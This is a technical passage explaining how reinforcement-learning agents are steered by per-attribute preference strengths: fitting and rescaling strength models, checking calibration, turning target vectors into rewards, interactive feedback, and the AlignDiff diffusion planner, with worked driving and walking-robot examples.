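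We would expect those answers from people who always see the difference but answer at random 10% of the time. Christiano and colleagues built this 10% chance of a random answer into their reward model. Allowing for it matters more in a strength model, because users rely on the spacing of the scores as well as their order.

### What the numbers mean

As with overall rewards, adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so a single score cannot be read as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Clip A's raw safety score of 0 does not mean that the turn was completely unsafe. The constant can be different for each attribute, so a car's raw speed score of 2 cannot be compared with its raw safety score of 1.

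The unit of the scores depends on how consistently people answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) multiplies every score by a factor $\beta$ for the annotator's reliability. Doubling $\beta$ and halving all the scores gives the same predicted probabilities, so the labels cannot show whether the annotators are reliable or the behaviours differ greatly. If a sharper video raised agreement that B is safer than A from 95% to 99%, the gap between their fitted scores would grow from 2.94 to 4.60, even though neither car drove differently.

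At 100% agreement, the best gap is infinite, because moving the scores further apart always fits the labels slightly better. Butler and Whelan cite a condition that Lester Ford proved in 1957: all the estimates are finite unless the items can be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison with the other. The rule adherence labels come close to allowing such a division. If nobody had preferred C to A or B, then A and B would form one group and C the other, and the gap between the groups would have no limit.

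Ford's condition applies to models that fit a separate strength for each item, but a flexible network has the same problem when it can predict every label correctly. Its scores keep growing until training stops, so they depend partly on training time and not only on how much people agree.

Guan and colleagues clip the summed scores to between −20 and 20 for numerical stability. A lead of 20 means odds of nearly 500 million to one, so the limit hardly restricts a model of fallible people. Their labels, however, came from scripts, which are always consistent, and the score for step size reached 18.5 in one walker example. Trajectories above the limit all get the same score, so the model cannot rank them. The 2014 paper on failures of Ford's condition instead adds a penalty to the fit, which keeps the estimates finite. A simple version gives each side an extra half-win, so twenty wins to none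 becomes 20.5 to 0.5, a lead of 3.71.

### Rescaling to between 0 and 1

Users can hardly ask for a safety of 1.95. Dong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues therefore take the lowest and highest score on each attribute in the dataset and rescale:

$$v_i(\tau) = \frac{z_i(\tau) - z_i^{\min}}{z_i^{\max} - z_i^{\min}}.$$

This removes the arbitrary constant and unit. Adding 100 to all the scores or doubling them leaves $v_i$ the same. But the scale then depends on the two most extreme trajectories.

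Suppose the dataset gains a turn in which the car hits the oncoming car, and 95% of people judge A safer. The new clip scores −2.94 and becomes the new minimum, with a safety of 0. A's safety rises from 0 to 0.5 and C's from 0.66 to 0.83, although both cars drive as before. A user who asks for a safety of 0.5 used to get driving between A and C, but now gets driving like A's, which passes 0.8 m from another car. Keeping the old minimum and maximum when adding data, or converting the old requests, avoids this problem.

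One badly scored clip can cause the same problem. It is safer to use the 1st and 99th percentiles as the ends of the scale, setting anything below them to 0 and anything above them to 1. Torne and colleagues subtract the average on each attribute and divide by the standard deviation. One strange trajectory among thousands barely changes either figure, but users then have to know that +1 means better than most and that +6 is probably beyond anything the agent has seen.

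Rescaling also hides how easily people could tell behaviours apart on each attribute. Suppose the smoothest turn in the dataset beats the roughest on comfort only 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41, while the range for speed is 2.94. After rescaling, both attributes run from 0 to 1, so a step of 0.1 on comfort is about seven times harder to notice than the same step on speed. A method that measures the distance to a target vector counts both steps equally, so it could give up a visible amount of speed for a gain in comfort that passengers can't feel. Printing the raw range beside each attribute would at least warn the user.

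In Dong and colleagues' example videos, a value of 0.5 means a normal walk for both leg preference and torso height, although the formula does not guarantee this. At a torso height of 0.1, the walker is almost kneeling.

### How many labels are enough

Dong and colleagues trained their whole system for the one-legged hopping robot on different numbers of script-generated labels. The score measures how closely the robot's behaviour matched the requested strengths, and higher is better.

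| Synthetic labels | Score |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.628 |
| 2,000 | 0.621 |
| 500 | 0.526 |

Cutting the labels by 80% had no detectable effect, since the scores varied by more than 0.01 between runs. Cutting them by 95% lowered the score by 16%. The hopping robot has only two attributes, speed and jump height, and scripted labels contain no careless mistakes, so 2,000 is an optimistic estimate of how many human labels harder attributes would need.

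Guan and colleagues report that about 200 labelled trajectories are enough to learn two attributes. They count trajectories and the orderings among them, not comparisons. A full ordering of 200 trajectories contains 19,900 pairs, and even an efficient sorting procedure needs about 1,250 comparisons to produce it. A second attribute doubles that number, so the two results are closer in labelling work than the figure of 200 suggests.

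The most useful figures come from human labels on the walker. Dong and colleagues set aside 800 of their 4,000 labelled pairs and trained the strength model on some or all of the rest. They also invited three of the annotators back to label the same 100 pairs. The last column shows how often all three agreed, excluding "equal" answers.

| Attribute | Accuracy with 800 pairs | With 1,600 | With 3,200 | All three annotators agree |
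|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 92% | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Torso height | 91% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| Stride | 83% | 83% | 83% | 93% |
| Leg preference | 83% | 81% | 82% | 97% |
| Humanness | 79% | 84% | 88% | 86% |

With 800 test pairs, differences of about two points are probably due to chance. Only humanness clearly improved with more labels, and it might well have kept improving. A model with 88% accuracy may still have room to improve, even though all three annotators agree only 86% of the time, because three people agree less often than two. If each person picks the majority's answer 95% of the time, all three will agree on about 86% of pairs, and a perfect model would match a single label 95% of the time.

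The leg preference result is harder to explain. People agreed almost completely when they did not answer "equal", yet four times as many labels did not improve the model, so more labels are unlikely to help. The cause may be the ambiguous instruction about when to answer "equal", and the money would be better spent on rewriting the question.

The accuracies are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues recorded the best result on the test pairs at any point in training. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the stopping point on a separate set of pairs.

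A reasonable start for the left turn is 2,000 pairs. Researchers can train on a quarter, a half and all of the training pairs, and plot the model's accuracy on each attribute. If accuracy has levelled off for speed but is still rising for safety, the next batch of annotators needs to answer only the safety question.

### Checking the fitted model

A good fit to the training labels is weak evidence that the model is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging models of this kind by their accuracy on held-out pairs, their calibration and the behaviour that results from using them, rather than by their raw scores. Accuracy and calibration can be checked before any agent is trained.

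Held-out pairs should contain only turns that don't appear in the training pairs. Suppose researchers draw 2,000 random pairs from 1,000 turns and set aside 400 pairs for testing. About 96% of the turns in the test pairs will also appear in the training pairs, so a network that memorised individual turns would pass the test but fail on new turns. Researchers can avoid this by setting aside 200 turns first, then drawing the training pairs from the other 800 and the test pairs from the 200.

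Accuracy records only whether the model picked the right side. Calibration is about how sure it was. A model is well calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives the first clip a 73% chance, people choose the first clip 73% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual measure, the expected calibration error. One sorts the pairs into groups by predicted probability and averages the mismatch, weighted by the number of pairs $n_m$ in each group out of $n$ in all:

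$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{observed share}_m - \text{average prediction}_m \right|.$$

Suppose a safety model makes the following predictions for 400 held-out pairs.

| Pairs | Average prediction | People who chose that clip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 100 | 75% | 71% |
| 200 | 95% | 85% |

The error is $0.25 \times 0.02 + 0.25 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.065$, and most of it comes from overconfidence about the pairs that look easiest. If the model exaggerated every gap by the same factor, rescaling would cancel the factor and the strengths would be unaffected. But the model stretches large gaps more than small ones, so the spacing between 0 and 1 is distorted too. Dividing all the scores by 1.7, for example, corrects the last group but turns the 75% into 66%, when the true figure is 71%. Allowing for careless answers, as in the example with the three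 times, would be a sensible first remedy.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration in reward models for language models. It also shows that pooling predictions can hide errors, because two groups of predictions that are wrong in opposite directions may average out. A strength model could be overconfident about humanness and underconfident about speed but look well calibrated overall, so each attribute needs its own calibration table.

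Neither check reliably catches a model that confuses two attributes. Suppose the faster car is also the less safe one in 90% of the pairs. A model that ignores distance and always rates the slower car as safer will be right on 90% of the held-out safety labels and wrong on the other 10%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs in which the usual relationship does not hold, and collect more of these pairs if there are too few to judge. This matters most for requests such as "fast and safe", because the data rarely contain that combination.

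Dong and colleagues' videos of the walker suggest this kind of confusion. At a humanness of 0.9, it runs much like a person. At 0.5 it leans on one leg, as if the right one were injured, and at 0.1 it shuffles in tiny steps. Limping is arguably less human than running, so the labels may be sound. But a user who asks for middling humanness and no leg preference has made conflicting requests, and couldn't know this from the attributes' names.

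A simulator allows a more direct test, which is to move the oncoming car's path 2 m further away in a recorded turn, leaving everything else unchanged, and score the turn again. The safety score should rise and the speed score should stay the same. If the speed score also changes, it partly depends on the gap between the cars, and the model needs more training pairs in which fast cars keep their distance.

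## Turning target strengths into a reward

A strength model can score a recorded turn, but an agent needs a reward to learn to turn differently. Guan and colleagues devised a way to derive a reward from a strength model, and Yuan and colleagues adapted it for Uni-RLHF. A user specifies target attribute strengths, and a program picks which of two recorded trajectories is closer to them. These choices are used to train a reward model, so people label nothing at this stage. The agent then learns from the reward model.

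### The nearer trajectory wins

Let $v(\tau)$ be the strengths of trajectory $\tau$ and $v^*$ the target vector. The distance between them is

$$d(\tau, v^*) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(v_i(\tau) - v_i^*\right)^2}.$$

In Yuan and colleagues' version, the nearer of two trajectories always wins:

$$y = \begin{cases} (1,0) & \text{if } d(\tau_1, v^*) \le d(\tau_2, v^*) \\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

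The result is a pseudo-label, which has the same form as a human answer but comes from the strength model. Suppose a passenger wants medium speed, full safety and full rule adherence, so the target is (0.5, 1, 1). The middle columns below show the squared difference between each clip's strength and the target on each attribute.

| Clip | Strengths | Speed | Safety | Rule adherence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
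| A | (1, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.12 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | (0.66, 0.66, 0) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1 | 1.07 |

B beats both others, and C beats A. The car that crosses a solid line therefore ranks above the car that passes 0.8 m from oncoming traffic. Most passengers would probably accept that ranking.

But C's lead over A is only 0.05, and a strength model can easily be wrong by that much. Guan and colleagues add a small slack $\xi$ for such cases. The first trajectory wins only if $d(\tau_1, v^*) < d(\tau_2, v^*) - \xi$, the second wins only if $d(\tau_1, v^*) > d(\tau_2, v^*) + \xi$, and any other pair gets no label. With a slack of 0.1, the program would still label B as better than both A and C but would leave out the pair A and C. Without slack, that pair would get as firm a label as the others. Dropping close pairs loses almost nothing, because the program can always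 draw another pair.

Yuan and colleagues also rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1 before they measure distances, while Guan and colleagues use the raw scores. If raw speed scores span 30 points and raw safety scores span 10, missing by half the range adds nine times as much to the squared distance for speed as for safety, even though nobody chose that ratio.

### How one attribute makes up for another

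Clip A has no safety and clip C has no rule adherence. Each miss adds 1 to the clip's squared distance, so the other attributes determine which clip ranks higher. If the passenger asks for a speed of 0.7 instead of 0.5, A's distance falls to 1.04 and C's to 1.06. The dangerous turn then ranks above the illegal one, even though the passenger still asks for full safety. The order changes when the requested speed passes 0.66.

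If the target is (1, 1, 1), the highest strength for every attribute, A and B are both 1 away from it, so a near collision counts the same as being slow. Yuan and colleagues' rule breaks ties in favour of whichever trajectory comes first in the pair. If A and B appear equally often in each order, the reward model learns to treat them as equally good.

Squaring limits how far closeness to the target on most attributes can make up for a large miss on one. With five attributes, a trajectory that misses each by 0.4 is 0.89 from the target, so it still scores better than one that misses a single attribute completely and matches the rest, which is 1 away. If it misses each by 0.5, it is 1.12 away and scores worse.

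A reward based on distance also penalises behaviour for having more of an attribute than the user asked for. If a passenger asks for a safety of 0.7, a turn that scores 0.6 gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.9. This makes sense for leg preference, where the ideal is in the middle, but few passengers would object to a car being safer than they asked for. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes an older formula by Wierzbicki that scores an option mainly by its worst shortfall from a reference point and counts any surplus in its favour. Weights and limits are other remedies. For example, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) lets users set a minimum acceptable level and a preferred level for qualities such as the realism of an image.

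One could also object to ranking A and B at all. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that someone who can't choose between a fast car and a safe one is being rational, and that researchers should keep this answer. Their extension of the Bradley-Terry model has four outcomes: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Incomparability becomes more likely the more the options' advantages conflict. On the raw scores, A leads B by 2.94 on speed, trails by 2.94 on safety and ties on rule adherence. With plausible settings ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ in their notation), the model predicts that an expert would call the two incomparable 93% of the time.

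Their annotators still answer only one question per pair, and working out a reward with several dimensions from those answers is harder than ordinary reward learning. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats conflicts in this way has a loss that is convex in the differences between options, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. Attribute comparisons avoid this difficulty by asking about speed and safety separately. Once a passenger has asked for (0.5, 1, 1), A and B also become comparable for that passenger. The objection matters most for requests like (1, 1, 1), where the user hasn't said what to give up.

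### A reward that depends on the target

The same pair of clips can get opposite labels. B beats A if the target is (0, 1, 1), and A beats B if it is (1, 0, 1). A reward model that saw only the clips would find these labels contradictory, so it also takes the target as an input. Its reward for one step is $r(s_t, a_t, v^*)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action. (Guan and colleagues leave out the action, because recordings don't always include it.) If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of these rewards over the two trajectories, then

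$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid v^*) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

and training minimises the usual cross-entropy, summed over targets as well as pairs:

$$L = -\sum_{v^*} \sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2)} \left[\, y_1 \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid v^*) + y_2 \log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1 \mid v^*) \,\right].$$

The training targets come from the recordings. Guan and colleagues draw three trajectories at random, treat the strengths of one as the target and label which of the other two is closer to it. If clip B is the target, C is 1.25 away and A is 1.41 away, so C is labelled as closer. A dataset of 1,000 turns contains almost 500 million such triples.

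These labels require no further human comparisons, but they add no information about how people judge the clips. If the strength model wrongly rates slow behaviour as safe, the reward model will learn the same error, however many labels are generated.

Drawing targets from recordings also means that every target in training is a combination that some recorded car achieved. If no recorded car was fast, safe and law-abiding all at once, the reward model never trains on (1, 1, 1) and has to extrapolate when a user asks for it. Guan and colleagues expect their reward to work for combinations missing from the data, and they test this.

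The reward model divides the assessment of a run among its steps. Guan and colleagues considered giving the agent the negative distance as a reward at the end of each run, but rejected this because such a reward is usually hard to optimise. Car A makes 60 decisions in its 6-second turn, and a single number at the end doesn't show which of them brought it within 0.8 m of another car.

A reward that scores one state at a time can rank behaviours differently from the distance rule. Suppose a user wants an average torso height of 0.5. A walker that holds its torso at 0.5 matches the request, and so does one that bobs between 0 and 1. The distance rule ranks them equally, but a step-wise reward that peaks at a height of 0.5 ranks the bobbing walker lower. Most users would welcome that here, but the mismatch could hurt in other cases, and Dong and colleagues criticise step-wise rewards in general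 for it.

### Training a policy that takes requests

Because retraining an agent for every passenger would be slow, Yuan and colleagues train one policy that takes the target as an input along with the state. They use TD3BC, an offline algorithm, meaning that it learns only from recorded trajectories. A value network, which also takes the target as an input, estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates while staying close to the recorded ones.

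During training, the target for each recorded trajectory is apparently the trajectory's own attribute strengths. For example, the strength model scores clip B as (0, 1, 1), the reward model rewards each step of the clip given that target, and the policy learns how to act when the target is (0, 1, 1). A user can later request different behaviour by changing the target.

Clip B by definition matches its own strengths perfectly, so a policy that merely imitated it whenever it received (0, 1, 1) would already match the target strengths fairly well. Yuan and colleagues don't report a version without the reward, so it is unclear how much the reward contributes.

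If every trajectory's target is its own strengths, the training data also contain no examples of what to do when a car is halfway through a turn like A's and the passenger asks for one like B's. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, illustrate this problem with a running robot that trips, ends up in a position that no recorded runner was in, and can't recover its style. They train on recorded steps paired with styles other than the ones those steps showed, so that the policy learns to switch from one style to another.

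Petitbois and colleagues also use no human comparisons. A short program sorts brief windows of each recording into categories such as "slow" and "fast", and the reward for a step is the estimated probability that it lies in the middle of a window of the requested category. For the left turn, a program could mark every window in which the gap falls below 1.5 m. This takes less work than asking people, and it rewards single steps directly instead of working from whole trajectories. But nobody can write a dependable program for humanness, and categories don't let a user ask for slightly more of an attribute. The estimates also depend on who was driving in the recordings, so a step may look dangerous only because those drivers usually went on to cut the corner.

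### The walking robot

Yuan and colleagues tested the whole procedure on the simulated two-legged walker, using the crowd workers' answers about five attributes on 4,000 pairs of clips. They tracked one policy on three targets: a fast walk, long strides and a high torso. Each target set the other two of these attributes to 0.5. The learning curves show the policy improving on all three targets during training.

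The distance rule rewards the robot for matching the values of 0.5, even though they look like "don't care" settings. The first target therefore combines top speed with only a medium stride. If the robot lengthened its stride to go faster, the loss on stride would offset the gain on speed, so the experiment may understate how fast the robot could go.

In a second test, they ran the trained policy for 1,000 steps and changed the target every 200 steps, or every four seconds at 50 steps per second.

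| Steps | Requested speed | Requested torso height |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 401–600 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 601–800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 801–1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Yuan and colleagues measured the walker's speed and height and report that both clearly follow the requests. This is the most convincing part of the experiment, because the robot has to go from a slow, low walk to a fast, upright one without falling, and the recordings may contain few such changes. The paper plots the curves but doesn't give numbers for how far the walker ended up from each request.

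To test humanness, five people watched three videos of the walker, with humanness set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and picked the most and least human without knowing the settings. All five correctly picked the most human video. One person got the least human wrong, and so must have picked the 0.6 video instead of the 0.1 video. Five people guessing at random would all pick the most human video only about once in 243 attempts, so the videos surely differed. But the test used only three videos, and asking more people about them would not show whether another walk at 0.6 would also fall between the other two in humanness.

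None of this shows that separate labels were worth collecting, because Yuan and colleagues did not train a walker on overall labels for comparison. Torne and colleagues include a suitable control in their work on robot manipulation: they keep the policy training method but replace the several rewards with one trained on people's judgements of "overall quality" for matching pairs. The same control for the walker would need a separate set of overall labels for each of its three goals. If the crowd workers had given their 20,000 answers as overall labels instead, each goal would have had over 6,000. Training on those labels would be a strong alternative, at least for anyone who wanted only those three kinds of walk.

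Such a comparison would also have to use the same kind of reward network on both sides, because a difference in networks could easily hide the effect of the labels. In Yuan and colleagues' benchmark of overall labels, TD3BC scored 26 on one walking dataset with a simple reward network and 84 with a transformer, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

### Saying "more" and "less"

Few people know the exact strength they want for an attribute, such as 0.7 for safety. In Guan and colleagues' system, the user watches the agent and says which attributes should be stronger or weaker. The program then adjusts the target and shows a new behaviour, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied.

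It finds the right number for each attribute by binary search. It starts with the range between the lowest and highest scores in the dataset, shows the behaviour for the midpoint, and halves the range after each answer. Suppose a passenger wants a speed of about 0.4. The first turn has a speed of 0.5, and the passenger says "slower", which rules out everything above 0.5. The next turn has a speed of 0.25, and the passenger says "faster". The third turn, at about 0.38, is close enough.

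The method depends on correct answers. A passenger who wants 0.6 but says "slower" at 0.5 by mistake will see 0.25, then 0.38, then 0.44, and will never get above 0.5 however often they ask for more speed. A real product would need a way to widen the range again.

Guan and colleagues call this method the global one because the strength model ranks all behaviours on each attribute. They also built a local method that has no strength model and no target vector. Its reward model takes as input the behaviour the user has just seen, the name of an attribute, and the direction of the change. It learns from pairs of trajectories in which the second differs from the first by a small but noticeable amount on one attribute and hardly at all on the others. If the user has just seen clip B and asks for more speed, a 10-second turn that stays 4 m from the other car would be a good answer. Clip A would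 be a bad answer because it increases the speed too much and also gets closer to the other car.

The local method can add attributes without lengthening the target vector, and the user doesn't have to set a value for every attribute. But it moves only one small step at a time, and its training data are harder to collect because someone has to find pairs that differ in just one respect and decide how much of a change is noticeable.

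### Results on four tasks

Guan and colleagues tested both methods on nine attributes in four simulated tasks: the lane change, the arm that lifts objects, a walker that varies in step size and softness, and a snake that varies in bend width, compression and speed. For each task they drew 20 targets that did not occur in the data. A trial succeeded if the behaviour came within a set tolerance of the target after at most 500 pieces of feedback. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten parts.

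Guan and colleagues' baseline learned a reward from overall comparisons, and they tried to make it strong. It repeatedly ran the policies that had generated the dataset and showed the run with the highest predicted reward, instead of training a new policy after every answer. They also tried several ways of choosing pairs and reported the best result. Each cell below gives their reported success rate and average amount of feedback in successful trials.

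| Method | Lane change | Lifting arm | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 95%, 4.0 | 100%, 2.8 | 85%, 4.2 | 100%, 3.8 |
| Global, attribute names as text | 100%, 3.1 | 100%, 2.5 | 80%, 6.4 | 95%, 3.8 |
| Local | 70%, 7.1 | 70%, 12.2 | 55%, 6.5 | 95%, 5.5 |
| Local, attribute names as text | 90%, 5.8 | 80%, 10.8 | 60%, 4.2 | 90%, 5.2 |
| Overall comparisons | 100%, 162 | 60%, 160 | 5%, no average | 100%, 85 |

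The global method needed 20 to 60 times less feedback than overall comparisons on the three tasks with an average for both. It was not always more reliable, since on the lane change the basic global method reached 19 of the 20 targets and overall comparisons reached all 20. The snake, with three attributes instead of two, was the hardest task for every method, and overall comparisons reached only one of its 20 targets.

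In the rows marked "as text", the model receives a language model's numerical encoding of the attribute's name instead of the attribute's position in a list. This seems to help the local method on the lane change, where successes rose from 14 targets to 18, but the improvement may instead come from those models having twice as many units in each layer.

The small numbers for the global method are about what binary search should give. Halving a range until it is a fifth to a tenth of its original size takes 2.3 to 3.3 steps. When Guan and colleagues repeated the test with a tolerance five to ten times finer, which should add another 2.3 to 3.3 steps, the basic global method needed 2.8 to 4.2 more. But its success rates fell to between 55% and 80%, compared with 25% to 45% for the basic local method and 5% to 35% for overall comparisons. The search is evidently quick, and the difficulty is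 getting the agent to match the target strengths exactly.

The feedback was simulated, at least for the walker, where a program rated softness from how fast the robot moved and how hard its feet landed. Guan and colleagues describe no human participants for the other three tasks either. A program's answers are always correct and consistent, and it can detect differences that a person would miss. Binary search benefits more from this than a method that learns from hundreds of answers and can tolerate a few mistakes.

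*PECAN* (2024) offers some evidence that people can steer a robot's style. Participants had three attempts per style to get a real robot to hand over a plate, place a cup or pour coffee at a requested distance from them. On new tasks, they needed fewer attempts with PECAN's interface than with the alternative. However, the screen displayed the robot's distance, so they could use that number to correct their attempts, whereas someone who wants softer footsteps has only their own impression to go by.

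### Labels paid for in advance

Guan and colleagues claim in their abstract that users can get the desired behaviour after giving feedback "just around ten times". That count leaves out the labels developers need before any user gives feedback. They need about 200 labelled trajectories, or about 200 edited pairs for the local method, whereas the baseline starts with no labels.

On the lane change, the global method takes about 2,500 comparisons to sort the trajectories, then saves each user about 158 answers. The savings equal the initial comparisons after 16 users, or after one user with 16 different wishes. For the walker, where overall comparisons needed less feedback, this takes 31 users or wishes. A company with thousands of passengers would make up for the sorting in a day. A laboratory that wants one good lane change would do better with overall comparisons, which reached every target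 in that task.

Guan and colleagues point out that the developers' labelling work is spread over all later users, and they name reducing it as a goal for future research. They also tried to do without the labels. They trained a neural network to summarise the lane changes in a few numbers, with no information about attributes. It put similar-looking manoeuvres close together but missed subtle differences, and none of its numbers ordered the manoeuvres in a meaningful way.

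### Failures at the extremes

Both methods failed more often when the target lay near the end of an attribute's range, such as a very soft or a very reckless walk. In one trial with the global method, the simulated user kept asking for longer steps. The program raised the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps got no longer and the search stalled. On the lane change, the agent failed to leave more room for the following car when the steering was very gentle. The local method sometimes repeated the behaviour it was supposed to edit, for example when the goal was to make a walker with very long steps tread more softly.

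The global method has two learned parts, so Guan and colleagues checked which one was causing the problem. The strength model's scores kept rising with the measured attributes even at the extremes, so they concluded that the reward model was the main cause. The reward model's task is much harder because it has to learn a different order of all trajectories for every possible target, while the strength model learns only one order per attribute.

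This is plausible, though the plots do not quite rule out the strength model as the cause. Scores can rise with the measurements and still be compressed near the top, where a step from 18.51 to 18.62 might reflect a large change in behaviour or none. To distinguish the two explanations, one could find the available run with strengths nearest to each failed target, without using the reward model, and measure whether it falls within the tolerance. If it does, the strength model was good enough and the reward model lost the information.

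## Planning directly from target strengths, and how four methods compared

Guan and colleagues traced most of their failures to the reward model. AlignDiff, the system built by Dong and colleagues, does not use one. It generates several short plans, uses the strength model to choose among them, and plans again after every action.

### Turning noise into a plan

AlignDiff makes its plans with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. A plan is a table of numbers with one row per time step. During training, the program takes a piece of recorded behaviour, $x_0$, and mixes it with random noise, $\epsilon$:

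$$x_t = \sqrt{\xi_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\xi_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 1 to 200. As it rises, $\xi_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the recording gradually disappears. A network receives the noisy table and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise.

Suppose $\xi_t$ is 0.64, one entry in the recording is 1.0 and the noise added to it is 0.5. The noisy entry is $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. If the network correctly predicts 0.5, the program can recover the original as $(1.1 - 0.6 \times 0.5)/0.8 = 1.0$.

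To generate a new plan, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, making a new prediction at each stage. Removing it all at once would give something like the average of every recorded turn, which might be a turn no driver would make. Dong and colleagues train on all 200 noise levels but generate plans using only 10 of them for the hopping robot and the walker, and 20 for the humanoid. At every stage, the program resets the first row to the agent's actual state so that the plan begins there. Different starting noise leads to different plans.

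### Strengths, tokens and the mask

A model trained this way produces whatever is common in the recordings. Steering it requires attribute strengths for every recorded piece, including the great majority that no annotator has seen. Dong and colleagues cut their 3.2 million steps of walker recordings into pieces of 32 steps, and the strength model scores each piece. Without overlap, that makes about 100,000 pieces, all labelled from 4,000 human comparisons.

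Dong and colleagues recommend choosing a length that captures the attributes, and they use 100 steps for the other two robots. For a left turn, 32 steps would cover only 3.2 seconds, and Car B's turn would need 110 steps.

The network does not receive the strengths as plain numbers. The program divides each attribute's range into $V$ equal intervals and gives every interval its own token:

$$\text{token}_i = \lfloor \text{clip}(v_i,\,0,\,1-\delta)\cdot V \rfloor + (i-1)V,$$

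where $i$ is the attribute's place in the list and $\delta$ is a tiny number that keeps a strength of 1 inside the last interval. With 100 intervals, speed has tokens 0 to 99, safety has 100 to 199 and rule adherence has 200 to 299. A passenger who asks for (0.5, 1, 1) therefore produces tokens 50, 199 and 299. The network learns a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token.

Rounding does little harm if the intervals are narrow. On the hopping robot, the matching score (explained below, higher is better) was 0.628 with 100 intervals, 0.626 with 50 and 0.597 with 10. The drawback of narrow intervals is that the network has to learn from the data that tokens 50 and 51 mean nearly the same speed, because the numbering doesn't encode this.

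Tokens also let the network distinguish a request for the lowest strength from no preference. The mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the user cares about. If AlignDiff multiplied the mask by the target strengths, a passenger who wants the slowest possible turn and one who doesn't mind about speed would both have a speed of 0. It multiplies the mask by the tokens' embeddings instead, so "slowest" becomes the embedding of token 0, which is usually a list of non-zero numbers, and "any speed" becomes a list of zeros. The program masks attributes at random during training, so the network gets examples of every combination.

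When Dong and colleagues replaced this encoder with a simple network that used 0 for both meanings, the walker's score fell from 0.621 to 0.544. They take this to confirm that the mask was the problem. It may be, but the simple network also lacked the tokens and the layer that combines them. Giving the simple network the mask as a separate input would have tested the explanation more directly.

### Guidance and the choice of a plan

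Even with the target as an input, the network tends to drift towards typical behaviour. The program corrects for this by predicting the noise twice at each stage, once with the target and once with everything masked, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, v^*, m) - w\,\epsilon(x_t).$$

Here $v^*$ is the target, $m$ is the mask and $w$ is the guidance scale, which Dong and colleagues set to 1.5. If the network predicts 0.2 without the target and 0.3 with it, the program uses $2.5 \times 0.3 - 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$. They found that a larger scale makes the robot change its behaviour sooner but can produce plans it cannot carry out, while a smaller scale is slower and more reliable.

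The program generates several plans under this guidance, and the strength model scores each of them. The paper then prints an instruction to "maximize" the squared distance

$$J(\tau) = \lVert (v^* - v(\tau)) \circ m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. That would select the worst plan. The paper's own algorithm takes the minimum, which is clearly what the method needs. For the target (0.5, 1, 1), the squared distances of turns like A, B and C are 1.25, 0.25 and 1.14, so minimising selects B and maximising would select the near miss. If the passenger cares only about speed, the mask is (1, 0, 0), the distances become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.03, and C wins even though it crosses a solid line.

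All this happens before every action, and with ten stages of noise removal it takes 0.286 seconds. The simulated car decides every 0.1 seconds, so a 6-second turn like A's would need about 17 seconds of computing. Five stages take 0.145 seconds, which is still too slow, and three take 0.089 seconds, which would be just fast enough.

Dong and colleagues report that cutting the number of stages from ten to five barely lowers the walker's score, from 0.628 to 0.621. But 0.628 ± 0.026 is also the hopping robot's main result, and 0.621 ± 0.023 is the walker's, both with ten stages. The table may have mixed up the two robots, in which case it doesn't show how much the faster setting lowers the score, and the measurement would need to be repeated before anyone relied on that setting.

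### Four methods, one strength model

Dong and colleagues compared AlignDiff with three other ways of producing behaviour from a target. All four learned from the same recordings and the same strength model.

- Conditioned imitation learns to predict the recorded action from the current state, the target and the mask.
- Sequence modelling does the same with a transformer that also reads the recent history, up to 32 steps for the walker and 100 for the other robots.
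- Reward-based learning trains a reward model on pseudo-labels and then a policy with TD3BC, much as Yuan and colleagues do. Dong and colleagues regard it as an improved version of Guan and colleagues' method.

Each trial started from a random state with a random target and mask. After the run, the strength model scored the behaviour, and the program calculated the error as the average absolute difference from the target. The matching score summarises many trials as the area under a curve, which plots the share of trials with an error below each threshold against the thresholds on a logarithmic scale. These are the scores with human labels.

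| Method | Hopping robot | Walker | Humanoid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned imitation | 0.305 | 0.322 | 0.262 | 0.296 |
| Sequence modelling | 0.387 | 0.341 | 0.272 | 0.333 |
| Reward-based learning | 0.300 | 0.435 | 0.262 | 0.332 |
| AlignDiff | 0.485 | 0.597 | 0.313 | 0.465 |

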